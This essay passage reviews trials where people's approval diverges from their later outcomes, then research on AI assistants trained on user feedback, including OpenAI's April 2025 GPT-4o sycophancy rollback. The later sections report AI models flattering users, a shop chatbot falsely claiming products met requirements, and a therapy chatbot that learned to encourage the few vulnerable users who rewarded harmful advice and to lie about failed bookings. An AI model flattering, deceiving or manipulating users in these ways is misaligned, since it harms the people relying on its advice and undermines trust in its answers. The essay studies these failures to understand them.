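To test whether the version of a product that people like best also serves them best, a trial has to give people different versions, record what they think of them and then measure how they fare. Deactivation experiments don't do this. Education researchers ran trials that did long before AI assistants existed, and they could compare students' approval with their grades.

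### Popular professors and later courses

Many universities judge teaching by asking students to rate their professors. These ratings are hard to check against results because students usually choose their courses, so a popular professor may attract better students. Carrell and West (2010) avoided this problem in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* by studying the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Their data cover 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007.

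They concentrated on introductory calculus. All sections of the course had the same syllabus and exams, and the professors shared the marking, each grading one question for every student, so a lenient professor couldn't raise the marks of her own class. Afterwards everyone had to take more mathematics and engineering, even students who planned to major in the humanities. Carrell and West could therefore estimate two effects for each calculus professor, one on calculus grades and one on grades in the later courses. They related the two as follows:

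effect on later grades = ρ × effect on calculus grades + deeper learning

ρ is the share of the calculus gain from a good professor that students carry into later courses, and deeper learning is anything that helps them later without raising their calculus grade. The estimate of ρ is the covariance between professors' effects on calculus grades and on later grades, divided by the variance of their effects on calculus grades, or −0.0004/0.0028 ≈ −0.14. The covariance is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the cautious reading is that students carried none of the gain forward.

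When Carrell and West ranked the professors, students' ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with professors' effects on calculus grades and −0.31 with their effects on later grades. The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings. With a correlation of −0.31, the higher-rated of two professors would be better for students' later grades only about 40% of the time.

Carrell and West can only speculate about the reason. Professors saw the exam in advance, so some may have taught mainly what it covered while others taught the subject more broadly. Senior professors' students did worse in calculus than junior lecturers' students but better afterwards, which fits that explanation.

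The effects are small. A calculus professor who was one standard deviation better than average at preparing students for later courses raised their grades in those courses by only 0.05 SD. Choosing a professor who was one standard deviation more popular would lower a student's later grades by roughly 0.31 × 0.05 ≈ 0.016 SD. The correlations also depend on uncertain estimates for individual professors. In a version of the paper that reports on all subjects, Carrell and West call student ratings "poor predictors" of later achievement, a weaker claim than that higher ratings predict lower achievement.

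### Classes that feel less effective

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) compared approval with learning in single lessons. They randomly divided 149 Harvard physics students into two groups. In a class on static equilibrium, one group listened to a polished lecture while the other tried the problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. In the next class, on fluids, the groups swapped methods. Both methods used the same handouts and solutions. At the end of each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question test written by someone who hadn't seen the teaching materials.

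Students scored 0.46 SD higher on the test after the active classes than after the lectures, but they rated their own learning 0.56 SD lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, a typical student from an active class would be at about the 68th percentile of the lecture group on the test and the 29th on perceived learning. Students were also more likely to say they wanted all their physics classes taught the same way after the lectures than after the active classes. A department that relied on the survey would have chosen the less effective method.

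In interviews with 17 of the students, 15 called the active classes disjointed and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. Deslauriers and colleagues think students took their struggle as a sign that they weren't learning and the smoothness of the lecture as a sign that they were. Students who already knew more physics judged their learning more accurately.

Some of this disapproval seems to have rested on a factual mistake. When the 17 students saw the results, 14 said they would study differently. In another course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start of term explaining the findings, and by the end of term more than 65% of students said their opinion of active learning had improved. That course had no comparison group, so some of them might have changed their minds anyway. Students who knew the findings would still have some reason to prefer lectures, since 16 of the 17 had found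 the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow.

Students took the test minutes after the survey, so it showed that they misjudged what they had just learned but did not measure how much they remembered at the end of the year.

### Practising with a chatbot

Pupils who practise mathematics with an AI assistant can make the opposite mistake and overestimate how much they have learned. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). The researchers randomly assigned each classroom to one of three groups. One group practised with a ChatGPT-like interface to GPT-4, one with a tutor built on the same model with advice from teachers, and one with only notes and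 a textbook. After each of four practice sessions, the pupils took an exam on the same topic without help.

KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that for every 10 practice problems that pupils without AI solved correctly, those with the ordinary chatbot solved about 15 and those with the tutor about 23. In the exam, compared with pupils who had practised without AI, the ordinary chatbot's users scored 17% lower and the tutor's users scored about the same.

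The tutor gave hints but withheld the answers, and these safeguards prevented the harm. However, its users did no measurably better on the exam than textbook users, despite solving more than twice as many practice problems. A company that judged the products by problems solved would rank the tutor first, the ordinary chatbot second and the textbook last, even though the chatbot's users did worst on the exam.

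According to The Hechinger Report, pupils who had used ChatGPT did not think it had made them learn less. This is weaker evidence of approval than a rating, but it suggests that a survey asking pupils whether the chatbot had harmed their learning would not have revealed the problem.

An exam without AI is still a relevant measure even if these pupils will have AI when they work, because they have to sit exams without help and some will need the mathematics to learn more of it. PsyPost also argues that people need enough skill of their own to notice when a model is wrong, though that argument weakens as models make fewer mistakes.

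It is unclear how far the result applies to newer models. A meta-analysis of university studies, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no reliable difference in learning between ChatGPT versions 3.5 and 4, perhaps because the tasks rarely needed the stronger model. Both versions are now old. A model that solves every practice problem might well widen the gap between practice and exam performance, unless it withholds answers as the tutor did. FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as further evidence that students use AI to skip the mental effort that learning requires, but adds that the paper does not settle how much harm this does.

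A developer can sometimes improve both approval and learning, because students don't necessarily dislike the more effective method. KQED describes a trial from the same autumn in which fewer than 200 Harvard students used an AI tutor for some of their introductory physics. They learned more than twice as much as in their usual class, in less time, and said they felt more engaged and motivated.

### Advice that takes the user's side

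No exam measures how well someone handles a quarrel, but researchers can ask people what they intend to do about it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either sided with them or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it in an eight-turn chat with an AI model that did one or the other.

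The table gives the differences, on scales from 1 to 7, between people in the live chat who got model replies that took their side and people who got disapproving ones.

| Question | Difference in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.46 | About +9% |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.61 | +13% |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 | +25% |
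| Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship | −0.49 | −10% |

Willingness to repair fell more in the imagined disputes, by 28% and 21%. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a reply that took their side. People rated a reply lower when told it came from an AI rather than a human, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

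Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after the conversation and didn't find out whether anyone later apologised or whether a friendship recovered. Willingness to apologise was also less clearly a good thing in the live chat. Reddit users had judged the imagined disputes, but nobody had heard the other side of the real ones, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

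The experiments also had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery lowering people's willingness to repair and how much came from disapproval raising it. Both probably contributed. The researchers tried writing neutral replies, but people often took them as agreement.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that disapproval accounts for part of the effect. The team, which included Cheng and Lee, ran a separate experiment with 1,099 people that compared flattering advice about conflicts with impartial advice. After one conversation, people given flattering advice blamed the other person no more than those given impartial advice, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Blame and perspective-taking differ from willingness to apologise,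 so the two results can both be right.

In another trial, described in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British participants talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships, 75% later said they had followed its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* gives the share as 60% for serious problems and high-stakes recommendations, and says the follow-up came two weeks after the conversation. The summary of *People readily follow personal advice from AI* reports no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation. Developers could therefore be misled if they took people's willingness to act on advice as a sign of its value, since the advice here brought no measurable benefit or harm on average.

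### A month of talking to ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Seven of the researchers worked at MIT and four at OpenAI.

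People assigned the engaging voice spent the most time with the chatbot, at 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. The engaging voice would therefore have won an A/B test judged by time spent. After four weeks, however, the researchers found no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use, according to the revised abstract.

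By contrast, the first version of the paper reported that people who used voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, once the researchers had adjusted for daily use. But the type of chatbot affected how long people used it, so the adjustment undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. Six minutes of use a day is typical for people given an engaging voice but unusually high for people given text, so the adjustment compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users. If keen users tend to be lonelier, this comparison will make text look worse than it is.

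Across all the conditions, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the month, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so people who became lonelier that month for other reasons may have responded by talking to it more.

On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

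### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking something (getting pleasure from it) from wanting it (being driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a smoker may keep craving cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. A thumbs-up is closer to a measure of liking, and a return visit is closer to a measure of wanting, so a company can see one rise while the other falls.

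Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this divergence in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a study of 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, setting its warmth on a scale from −1 to 1 by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. The warmest version joked, talked about feelings and claimed to have had experiences, while the coldest was formal and distant.

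In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between the two. A developer who tested each version for one session would have been right that people found the warm ones more engaging, but would have overestimated the lasting difference.

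Wanting followed a different pattern. People felt sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended, by an average of 6 points out of 100, and this gap widened over the month. The sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access. They also said more often that they would seek AI companionship in future, again by about 6 points. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did so. This was the only behavioral measure of attachment here, and it did not differ significantly between warm and cold versions overall.

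Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by their individual trends. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern they treat as a sign of dependency. This figure alone is weak evidence, because random trends would put about a quarter of people in each of the four possible groups. The comparison between randomised versions is more informative. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who had a warm version than among those who had a cold one, or one extra person in every 23. Between people who discussed personal topics with a warm version and those who discussed politics with a cold one, the difference was one extra person in every 11.

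The warm and cold versions differed little in their effects on health. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 SD, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.05. The difference in social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, was 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). The emotional health result is precise enough to rule out a difference as large as the 0.06 SD effect that researchers found when people left Facebook. Everyone in this comparison used an AI model for a month, so the result doesn't rule out an effect that both versions share.

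The trial did find one small case in which approval and health moved in opposite directions. The researchers randomly assigned some people to discuss personal matters and others to discuss British politics. People rated the personal conversations 2 points more likeable, but ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than the politics group. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with people in a separate study who had talked to the model only once. The political conversations seemed to have helped and the personal ones seemed to have made no difference, so they suggest that the personal group missed a benefit rather than suffered harm. This evidence is weaker because they did not randomise people between the two studies. People also rated the personal conversations about 4 points less helpful than the political ones, so a company would have got a more useful warning by asking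 about helpfulness than by asking about likeability.

Participants had to talk to the model every weekday, so the trial could not show whether wanting to use the model more leads people to use it more. For use after the trial, it measured only what participants said they intended to do.

### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues tested flattery over a longer period. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those assigned an AI had twelve conversations with it over three weeks about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which people might be about to do something unwise, so that agreement from the AI could harm them.

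People who had the flattering version felt more understood by it than the other groups did by theirs, rated the conversations as more helpful, and felt better after them. By the end, they were less satisfied than the neutral group with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD).

The researchers had planned to measure this satisfaction as an exploratory outcome. Of their four main outcomes, only one changed clearly. The flattered group's preference for getting personal advice from friends and family over AI was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's. The flattering version had no significant effect on how well participants felt other people understood them, their willingness to admit they might be wrong, or how they rated themselves against the average person. It also did not change their general mood or how much time they spent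 with others.

Three weeks of being easily understood may have made conversations with friends seem like harder work. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single flattering conversation made participants expect that getting a friend, relative or partner to understand them would take slightly more effort (0.18 SD). The lower satisfaction might also be a chance finding among many measures, although it remained statistically significant after a correction for comparing several groups. The flattered group saw other people as much as before, so any harm so far was in how they felt about those meetings.

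Another 500 people tried all three versions for three turns each, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering version, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. These people weren't in the three-week trial, so the data don't show whether the people who liked flattery most were the ones who became less satisfied with their friends.

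### Why exams give clearer answers

The table compares the trials. The delay is the time from when people gave their approval, or showed it by using the product, to the later measurement.

| Trial | Signal | Later outcome | Delay | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrell and West | Ratings of professors | Grades in later courses | Months or more | Opposite, but small |
| Deslauriers and colleagues | Feeling of having learned | Test score | Minutes | Opposite |
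| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Practice problems solved | Exam without AI | Right after practice | Opposite |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | Practice problems solved | Exam without AI | Right after practice | Signal up, outcome unchanged |
| Cheng and colleagues | Quality rating, wish to return | Willingness to repair a quarrel | None | Opposite, for intentions |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Following the advice | Well-being | About two weeks | No lasting benefit over casual talk |
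| Fang and colleagues | Minutes of use a day | Loneliness, dependence, contact with people | Up to four weeks | Signal up, no significant difference in outcome |
| Kirk and colleagues, warm or cold AI | Rating of how engaging it was | Emotional and social health | Up to four weeks | Signal up, no significant difference in outcome |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Feeling understood by the AI | Satisfaction with social life | Up to three weeks | Opposite on this measure, no difference on most others |

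The gap between approval and later outcome is clearest in the trials with an exam, partly because exam scores don't depend on the student's opinion. A pupil who wrongly thinks she understands fractions will still get the questions wrong. In a well-being survey, the same person reports both the approval and the outcome. If flattery made people expect more from their friends, they would report less satisfaction even if the friends behaved exactly as before.

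An exam also measures what the lesson was meant to change. Well-being depends on work, money, health, family and much else, so a few minutes a day with a chatbot will seldom move it far. The rule used earlier for A/B tests shows how much this matters. With effects in standard deviations, it becomes

people per group = 16 / effect²

A trial would need about 76 people per group to detect the 0.46 SD difference that active classes made to test scores, and 6,400 per group to detect a 0.05 SD effect on well-being. Adjusting for how people felt at the start, as Kirk and colleagues did, reduces the number needed, but most trials of AI assistants are still too small to detect a 0.05 SD effect reliably.

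People also agree more readily about what an exam result means. If a chatbot lowers a pupil's mathematics score and does nothing else for her, she has learned less of what she was there to learn. It is harder to say what it means when someone is slightly less satisfied with her friends but sees them just as often and is in the same mood as before.

Exam scores can mislead too. In Carrell and West's data, the calculus exam was a short-term measure, and the professors who raised scores on it did not improve their students' later results. Deslauriers and Bastani tested people within minutes or hours of the lesson, so their tests are more like that calculus exam than the courses that followed it. The largest gaps in the table are therefore between approval and what people could do the same day. The one trial that tracked learning into later courses found a much smaller gap.

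Like exams, trials of AI advice could measure outcomes that other people can check. Researchers studying quarrels could ask the other person, six months later, whether they had received an apology. To study business advice, researchers could randomly assign people to a frank or a flattering assistant and compare their financial accounts after a year.

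## AI assistants trained on user approval

In the trials of flattering advice, researchers set up the assistants to flatter people. A commercial assistant can learn to flatter without anyone intending it, because developers train assistants partly on answers that people approve of.

### From a heart to a habit

The usual preference model learns from people who compare two answers. Most users never do this, but some react to a single answer, and a developer can train on those reactions too. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta did so with the heart emoji that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message:

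1. The team collected a million conversations and recorded whether the last answer in each had received a heart. Users give one to only about 0.1% of answers, so the team raised the share in its data to 10%.
2. It trained a second model to predict the probability that an answer would get a heart.
3. The assistant wrote four answers to each new request, and the second model scored them.
4. Training made the assistant more likely to write answers like the top-scoring one. The team repeated the last two steps thousands of times.

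The team also rewarded helpfulness and safety, using the judgements of expert annotators. It then tested three versions on live users, with at least a million requests for each.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from live users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The assistant therefore learned to say goodbye, and in one example it replied to a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been. Its tone also became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so this part of the reward did little to improve accuracy.

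Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they are correlated with retention. When the share of a new user's answers that got a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. But the 28% increase in hearts only raised the share of answers that got one from 0.1% to 0.128%. Even if hearts caused people to stay, an increase that small would raise the odds of their staying by about 0.02%, and a chatbot that says goodbye too early might well drive people away.

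### Rating advice before acting on it

Someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice influences the guess. The café owner expected to succeed because the assistant had praised her plan. Training an assistant to get high ratings therefore rewards it for raising people's hopes as well as for helping them, and raising hopes is often easier.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two chatbots to advise customers in a simulated shop. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see the product details. One chatbot was trained on ratings given right after the advice, and the other on ratings given after a simulation had shown what the customer ended up with. A language model played the customers and the raters. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that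 televisions had 8K resolution when none of them did.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with the two chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once buyers knew whether the product met the requirement | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

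In an A/B test based on the first rating, the chatbots would have looked about equally good. The second training method works even if the simulation is imperfect, because the chatbot can't improve a simulated outcome by making the product sound better. But these shoppers weren't spending their own money, and whether they had chosen well depended on a single fact revealed minutes later. Simulating the café's first year would require a model to predict which cafés fail.

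Waiting for the real outcome creates a different problem. Suppose the developer learned a year later that the café had closed. By then, the owner might have had three hundred conversations with several versions of the assistant, and the rent might have gone up, so the developer couldn't tell which answers to discourage. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a credit-assignment problem, in which training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful when outcomes are late and rare.

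### The first evidence of flattery

By 2023 researchers had evidence that assistants flattered people, but it was less clear that human approval was the reason. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument when users said they liked it or had written it. When users questioned correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake 98% of the time.

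To look for a cause, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of answers in which people had picked the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. However, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

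The preference model used to train Claude 2 had similarly mixed preferences. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed a misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. Reinforcement learning with this model made some kinds of sycophancy more common, while using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers made two kinds less common. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

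Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what could happen if developers trained models directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They again used language models to play the users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Only 2% rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, and the rest rewarded sound advice. The trained model encouraged the 2% and gave everyone else sound advice. It could identify the 2% from users' background information, even when that information did not describe them as gullible.

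Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original. A developer's A/B test would probably have favoured this model, since it pleased both groups. Attempts to prevent the problem had limited success. In another setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed and it learned to lie to users by saying it had booked the trip. When the researchers filtered out training conversations that another model judged harmful, the chatbot learned to talk people out of travelling instead.

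The researchers decided how the simulated users would react, so the experiment can't show how many real people reward bad advice. It does suggest that user feedback carries a risk that is mostly absent from paid ratings. An assistant usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, but it may have a great deal about a user.

### How strong the pull towards agreement is

Later work makes it possible to say more about when training on approval increases flattery. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider a user who holds a false belief and an assistant that can either agree or correct it. In the textbook version of training,

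odds of agreeing after training / odds before = average of e^(score/β) over agreeing answers / average of e^(score/β) over correcting answers

where β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Very high scores dominate these averages. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten flattering answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Flattery then averages only 0.3. With β at 10, training is gentle and lowers the odds of flattery by about 6%. With β at 0.5, it multiplies them by about 5.6. A developer who compared average scores and tried a gentle version first would have had no warning.

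The result also depends on how often the assistant flatters to begin with. If it flatters once in 10,000 answers, even the factor of 55 from the earlier business-plan example raises that only to about once in 180.

Shapira and colleagues also used publicly available preference models to score real answers to factual questions. In each prompt, the user had suggested a wrong answer or doubted the assistant's answer. For about 30–40% of these prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than corrections. Picking the top-scoring answer from a larger set increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others, so optimising for approval made the answers more truthful on most prompts.

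Human choices are similarly mixed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets of human choices and distinguished warranted from unwarranted agreement. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other 28% of the time, less agreeable 20% of the time and equally agreeable otherwise. When one answer was more agreeable, voters therefore chose it about 59% of the time. This is close to the 60% that became 98% in the business-plan example, so even a weak preference may be harmful.

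Much of this preference was reasonable, however, because the user was right. The most worrying result involves users' mistaken claims about morality or other people. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer to these claims won 23 percentage points more often than it lost. In Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries compared answers, it lost slightly more often than it won. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that people favour agreement most when they judge answers to their own questions. The Chatbot Arena result fits that idea, though the two collections differ in many other ways.

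An assistant could also become sycophantic even if its developer ignored thumbs-up ratings. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that preference training on neutral material can make a model more likely to abandon correct answers under pressure, depending on which model generated the material.

Anderson and colleagues propose that developers offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term well-being. A user could ask the assistant to act as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator, or a coach that challenges her. Days or weeks later, the developer would ask volunteers whether they regretted the conversation or had made progress towards their goals. It could use the answers to train a model that predicts how a conversation will turn out, or to favour whole conversations that people did not later regret.

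The mode would be optional and users could overrule the assistant at any time, which answers much of the objection that it is paternalistic. The café owner might well have chosen the coach, since she would have said she wanted frankness. But people who depend on an assistant's praise may be the least likely to turn the praise off. The paper is a proposal without a trained model, so it is not yet known whether volunteers would answer often and honestly enough for a model to learn from them.

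### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's fullest account of how it came to release a flattering model. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

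The combined model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions before users see it. OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the company had tested several candidates on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

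Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the company's launch tests measured sycophancy, so managers had to weigh good test results against a few people's impressions. They went with the test results, and OpenAI later called that decision "the wrong call".

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep them talking. According to three employees, the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

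OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about unearned praise. One jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

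### What caused the flattery

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model became overly supportive as a result. OpenAI was more cautious in its longer account of 2 May. Its "early assessment" was that the update's changes may each have contributed to the flattery when combined. It believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

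Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler conclusion from inside OpenAI, that the company had given too much weight to conversations users liked. This explanation is plausible, especially since Meta's assistant became more effusive when its developers gave more weight to hearts. But neither of OpenAI's accounts describes training the same model again without the new reward, which would be the obvious check.

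### Whether users liked the flattery

The episode could equally be a failure to measure what pleases users, although it is often taken as proof that what pleases users can harm them. People objected within days, long before any bad advice could have done them much harm, so the A/B test failed to predict satisfaction even over the following weekend. Perhaps praise becomes tiresome when it is repeated in answer after answer. Users could also compare their answers online after the launch, and praise means less to someone who sees that everyone gets it. OpenAI says only that its tests lacked the right signals. If the problem was measurement, a longer test that asked users whether the assistant was honest might have been enough.

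On the other reading, many users liked the flattery, and the complaints came from a minority. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe those who hated the update as OpenAI's "most vocal users", and neither account includes a count of them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the late-March version the company restored was also too flattering. Hundreds of millions of people had used that version for about a month without a comparable outcry, so users may object to flattery mainly when it is clumsy.

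People had also become attached to GPT-4o. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusional ideas. Some users said the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman had promised to let ChatGPT be friendlier again, and users can now choose its personality. That month, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. If this attachment was widespread, measuring satisfaction over a longer period would also have favoured the warmer model.

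The people who mourned GPT-4o had used it for months. The April update was fully available for only about three days, so they were not asking for that version back. They may have missed the model's warmth rather than its tendency to agree with them. An assistant can be kind about a business plan and still say that the rent is too high. Both readings could well be right about different people, since someone who wants help with a spreadsheet has less use for praise than someone who confides in the assistant every night.

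Neither interpretation is based on a measurement of anyone's long-term interest. The A/B test had assigned users at random, so OpenAI could in principle have compared how the groups were doing months later. But it then gave the update to everyone and later withdrew it from everyone, so little of that comparison remained possible.

### What developers changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said it would treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results were good and the evidence was testers' impressions. This addresses the decision it regretted. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

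OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction in its training feedback. That should help with praise that users tire of, but not with a case like Dan's, since he is still satisfied after three years.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out how the company wants its assistant to behave, comes closer to addressing Dan's case. Anthropic says it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment. It wants Claude to hold people's attention only as a caring friend would, so that they return because they benefit and not because they feel compelled to.

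The constitution allows people to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. If a person depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support. The constitution also warns against moralising and against imposing one idea of a good life. It does not say how Claude should recognise what a particular person would endorse, the same difficulty philosophers have with reflective preferences.

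Such a document can affect training because a model can grade answers against it, replacing users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. But AI graders have their own biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose instructions stressed values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. The trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect; randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

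### Whether sycophancy has fallen

Anthropic has published some evidence that its own models flatter less. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they did not.

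Anthropic then wrote practice conversations based on the ways people push back about relationships. Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the constitution. In a test on relationship advice, the next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic says much else had changed between the models, so it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training.

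The test may somewhat overstate the new model's advantage over earlier versions. Anthropic built it from real conversations in which those versions had behaved sycophantically, so it will tend to make them look worse than they usually are. On the other hand, the new model had to continue from the sycophantic answers as if it had written them, which made the test harder.

A developer can also overcorrect. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more often discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A discouraging assistant could do harm, for example by talking someone out of opening a café that would have succeeded.

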